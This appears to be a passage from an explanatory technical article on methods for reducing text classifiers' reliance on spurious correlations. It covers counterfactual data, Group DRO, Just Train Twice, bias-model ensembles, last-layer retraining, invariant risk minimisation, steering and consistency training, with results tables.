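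Partial balancing requires knowing which features to balance, and Eisenstein argued that this takes knowledge of the task. Serrano and colleagues' phrase counts also show that balancing the chosen features can unbalance others that nobody is monitoring.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy about it. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults. They would prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and other contexts that override the defaults, and models that can decline to answer. In their example, RoBERTa-large classified a sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence, though it mentioned the writer's "great surprise" at a film without indicating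 whether the surprise was pleasant.

### Editing a text until its label changes

People can also make counterexamples by editing a text just enough to reverse its label, for example by changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the pizza was awful". Suppose 90 of 100 reviews mentioning pizza are positive. Adding an edited copy of each gives 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so "pizza" no longer predicts the label. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

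Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton built such data for sentiment and NLI in a 2020 paper. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that combining it with the original data made models rely less on spurious correlations in those benchmarks. However, Joshi and He found in 2022 that edited data can make other spurious correlations worse, as Serrano and colleagues note.

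Both results make sense because an edit balances only the words it leaves unchanged. The words it changes reflect the editor's habits. If editors usually turn an entailment into a contradiction by adding "not", they strengthen the link between "not" and contradiction, which NLI models already rely on too much. The edited SNLI examples described earlier had this effect.

### Training for the worst group

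Other methods keep the data and change the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

$L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training examples, and $C$ is an adjustable constant. The second term gives small groups extra priority, because a model can fit a few examples without learning anything that helps with new ones. With $C=5$, it adds 0.128 to the loss of the smallest MultiNLI group and 0.019 to that of the largest.

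In the beer review example, suppose a change to the model would raise the loss on aligned reviews from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the loss on conflicting ones from 1.2 to 0.5. If we ignore the second term, the changed model would be worse under ERM, because the average loss would rise from 0.155 to 0.215. It would be better under group DRO, because the highest group loss would fall from 1.2 to 0.5.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also works poorly if the model fits all the training data, as BERT nearly does on MultiNLI. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so minimising the highest one changes the model little. Researchers therefore often stop training early or penalise large weights.

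The method in *Just Train Twice* (2021) doesn't need group labels for the training data. It trains an ordinary model for a short time, collects the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. In the beer reviews, a first model that had learned only the style rule would get exactly the 500 conflicting reviews wrong. After longer training, it might get none wrong, and there would be no examples to give more weight when training the second model.

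Developers must decide how long to train the first model, and they do so using validation data with group labels (*Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, 2023). The first model also tends to get mislabelled examples wrong, so the second may put extra weight on them.

### Pairing the classifier with a biased model

A developer who can describe the shortcut may not need group labels at all. In a bias-model ensemble, one model learns only the shortcut, and the main classifier trains alongside it. One common version, called a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales them to add up to one:

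$$\hat p(y)=\frac{p_{\text{main}}(y)\,p_{\text{bias}}(y)}{\sum_k p_{\text{main}}(k)\,p_{\text{bias}}(k)}$$

Training minimises the loss of the combined prediction, but developers use only the main classifier afterwards. Suppose there are two labels, and the bias model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 because of a negation word, while the main classifier gives it 0.5. The combined probability of "contradiction" is 0.9. If that label is correct, the loss is only 0.11, so the example does little to train the main classifier to rely on the negation word. If the correct label is "entailment", the loss is 2.30, and the main classifier would have to give "entailment" a probability of 0.9 to raise its combined probability to 0.5.

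Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, tested how powerful the bias model should be. A bias model that is too weak can't capture the shortcut, but one that is too powerful may also learn the core feature, leaving the main classifier with less training signal for it. On MultiNLI examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, an ordinary BERT classifier got 28.6% right. Adding a logistic regression model as the bias model raised this to 38.9%, a very small BERT to 45.3%, and a full-sized BERT to 37.8%.

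They then chose the best bias model for each of several shortcuts and combined them.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 83.8% | 63.1% |
| Less weight on examples the bias model gets right | 83.9% | 65.1% |
| Product of experts, logistic regression | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| Self-distillation | 84.7% | 70.5% |
| Product of experts, chosen bias models | 81.5% | 70.6% |

Choosing the bias models carefully improved HANS accuracy but lowered performance on MultiNLI by 2.3 points. Self-distillation, which also trains on a teacher model's predictions, did equally well on HANS without that drop. The chosen ensemble did better on fact-checking, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 69.1% on a test designed to defeat shortcuts.

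Someone still has to know the shortcut in advance, and correcting for the wrong one can do harm. For example, adding a negation bias model sometimes lowered accuracy on HANS, which contains no examples with the negation shortcut. UNMASK's patterns, which Ravuru and Srivastava used in a similar way, are one possible source of shortcut descriptions.

### Retraining only the last layer

The cheapest of these methods leaves almost all of the trained classifier alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe it in three steps:

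1. Train the whole network by ERM on the skewed data.
2. Discard the output layer, and use the rest of the network to turn each held-out example into a vector.
3. Fit a new output layer to these vectors, using the same number of examples from each group.

The method repeats the third step ten times with different balanced samples and averages the resulting weights. A penalty pushes unhelpful weights in the new layer to zero. Only the held-out examples need group labels. MultiNLI's validation set has 613 examples in its smallest group, so a balanced sample of all six groups has 3,678 examples.

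Kirichenko and colleagues compared this method with others on BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy.

| Training | Group labels needed | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 65.9% / 82.8% | 55.6% / 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for tuning | 72.6% / 78.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 77.7% / 81.4% | 69.9% / 88.9% |
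| Last layer retrained | Validation data, for tuning and training | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

All three alternatives to ERM shrank the failure region without removing it. On CivilComments, they reached almost the same worst-group accuracy, which was still 17 to 22 points below average accuracy. Group DRO did best on MultiNLI, where its remaining gap was less than four points. Discarding data until the groups were equal in size gave a worst-group accuracy of only 68.9% on MultiNLI, perhaps because six groups of 1,521 leave fewer than 10,000 of the 206,175 training examples.

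These scores apply only to the groups that someone chose to label. For MultiNLI, *Just Train Twice* counts a hypothesis as negated if it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A hypothesis negated only by "not" is therefore grouped with those that have no negation, and the worst-group score could hide failures on such hypotheses.

### Did the classifier learn the core feature?

Last-layer retraining also helps explain the failures. A new output layer can correct them if the network encodes the core feature and the old layer gave it too little weight, but not if the network never learned the feature.

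Kirichenko and colleagues first studied this question using bird photographs, where the background is the shortcut. When the background matched the label in every training photograph, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. Replacing the background with plain grey at test time raised it to 94%, about as high as after training on balanced photographs. The network could therefore recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds caused it to misclassify many of them.

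The network may have learned to recognise birds from the many photographs it saw in pretraining, rather than from the skewed photographs. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained network that had not been trained on the bird dataset, fitted only a new last layer, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the rest of the network on the skewed photographs as well raised this to only 92.9%.

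Results were more mixed for networks trained without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object below, similar to those Shah and colleagues had used. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks classified 0% of the worst group correctly. A new output layer could still identify the lower object accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When just 1% of the training images were counterexamples, it could identify the car or truck too. Shah and colleagues had shown that such networks don't use the harder feature, but not that they fail to encode it.

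The best evidence for text comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who retrained the last layer of BERT models that had been trained in several ways. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after this retraining.

| Original training | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.5% → 72.6% | 61.0% → 78.8% |
| Classes weighted equally | 68.0% → 72.2% | 63.4% → 78.5% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 73.5% → 73.3% | 80.4% → 77.3% |
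| Group DRO, full training | 70.1% → 71.8% | 70.6% → 80.2% |

(These CivilComments scores use four broad groups rather than 16, so they aren't comparable with the previous table.)

On CivilComments, ERM was 19 points behind the early-stopped Group DRO model before output-layer retraining and slightly ahead after it. Most of Group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come from a better output layer rather than better features. Full training hurt Group DRO, but retraining the output layer reversed almost all of the drop in performance, so the longer training had not erased the core feature.

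Underuse therefore explains much of the failure on CivilComments. It explains less on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy stopped at about 73% whichever way the researchers trained the network. The remaining errors may occur because BERT never learned the relevant features, or because the examples are hard or mislabelled.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to selected features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. If an attempt to recover a feature from the last layer fails, the network may therefore still have computed that feature in an earlier layer.

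Retraining only the last layer also can't always replace training the whole network. Image classifiers often recognise objects by texture instead of shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images without reliable texture, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

### Penalising correlations that change

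Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces group labels with a different kind of information. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as reviews from different websites, in which the shortcut is more reliable in some than in others. IRM then looks for a classifier that suits all of them. The version that Grunenwald and colleagues tested minimises

$$\sum_e\left[R_e+\lambda\left(\frac{dR_e(w)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

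$R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies all the classifier's scores. The derivative shows whether the loss in one environment would fall if the classifier were more or less confident there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the experiment with label noise described earlier, the inserted word agreed with 70% of the labels in the first environment and 90% in the second, while the core feature could be right at most 80% of the time in both. The two are equally reliable overall, so ERM would not favor the core feature. A rule based on either feature alone does best overall with 80% confidence. That level is right for the core feature in both environments, so its penalty is zero. For the inserted word, it is too high in the first environment and too low in the second. The derivatives are about +0.139 and −0.139,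 which gives a penalty of $0.038\lambda$. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore makes the core feature the better choice.

Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on the nine combinations of dataset and mechanism described earlier. Both methods trained the same linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT, so any difference came from the objective. The table shows how many points IRM gained or lost relative to ERM, first on ordinary test data and then on test data with the correlation reversed.

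| Mechanism | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces feature | −5.6, +55.5 | −4.1, +38.1 | −2.2, +58.1 |
| Hidden common cause | −3.6, +13.7 | −11.7, +45.5 | −2.2, +6.9 |
| Selection | −5.5, +17.7 | −4.5, +8.0 | −7.8, +49.2 |

IRM lowered scores by 2.2 to 11.7 points on ordinary data and raised them by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the correlation was reversed. The drop is expected because the shortcut helps on ordinary data. Whether IRM is worth using depends on how likely the correlation is to change.

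If the shortcut is equally reliable in both environments, IRM has nothing to penalise and behaves like ERM. Small differences in reliability often helped in these experiments, and larger ones tended to help more, but the researchers had built the environments to differ in this way. According to their review of earlier work, IRM brought limited benefits when the environments were MultiNLI's natural genres, and did better when they were built to differ in a known bias.

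The researchers also tested IRM on *Bias in Bios*, with gender matching the typical profession in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. They reversed this link in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

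In another test, "Morgan Freeman" was inserted mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With empirical risk minimization (ERM), accuracy was 87.0% when the name appeared with its usual sentiment and 57.4% when it didn't. A strong invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalty narrowed the gap to 72.6% versus 67.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews without an inserted name from 75.9% to 71.6%.

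Freezing DistilBERT made the comparison fair, but it leaves open whether IRM works as well when the whole network is trained. A large network can fit the training data almost perfectly in every environment, even if it relies on the shortcut. The losses and their derivatives are then close to zero, so IRM's penalty may have little effect, a weakness that Group DRO shares.

### Correcting a model after training

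Steering changes a model's outputs while it is running, without retraining. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, which judged from hospital discharge summaries whether patients had each of 16 diseases. For hypertension, swapping a single gender word and nothing else changed the answer in 53.5% of cases.

Their method compares how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" at an early layer and at the last layer:

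- If the layers prefer different answers, it leaves the prediction alone.
- If they agree and the preference grows by more than a set amount, it pushes the output further towards that answer.
- If both prefer "yes" but the preference grows little, it pushes towards "no".

The push is proportional to the early layer's preference. Pushing towards an answer the model seems to prefer can still correct errors, because the model sometimes generates the other answer.

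The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong predictions and made 1.3% of the correct ones wrong. Across the 16 diseases, the share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, so most of the inconsistency remained. The share fell most for hypertension, to 38.0%, and rose for two diseases.

The developer doesn't have to know which feature is misleading the model, but does need labelled examples to choose the method's settings. The corrections still seemed to target errors related to gender, fixing 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed, compared with 4.9% of the others. Pushing every wrong prediction equally hard towards the right answer fixed both kinds at about the same rate, so the gender-related errors weren't simply easier to reverse. Sakib and colleagues did not trace the model's sensitivity to gender back to its training data, so skewed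 training data is only one possible cause.

Consistency training further trains a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated attempts. Most versions are inexpensive because they need no correct labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first fine-tuned open models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance were correlated with particular ratings. They then applied consistency training and tested the models with that correlation reversed.

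Five of the methods trained each model on answers it had generated itself. Results improved in half of 173 runs, as expected by chance. A model that has learned to link ambiance to a rating will probably apply that link to new reviews too, so its own answers contain few counterexamples to learn from. Two other methods trained models to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. Matching the models' answers lowered the failure rate by 13.2 points on average, while matching their internal activations raised it by 9.5, but neither effect was statistically significant over 20 runs.
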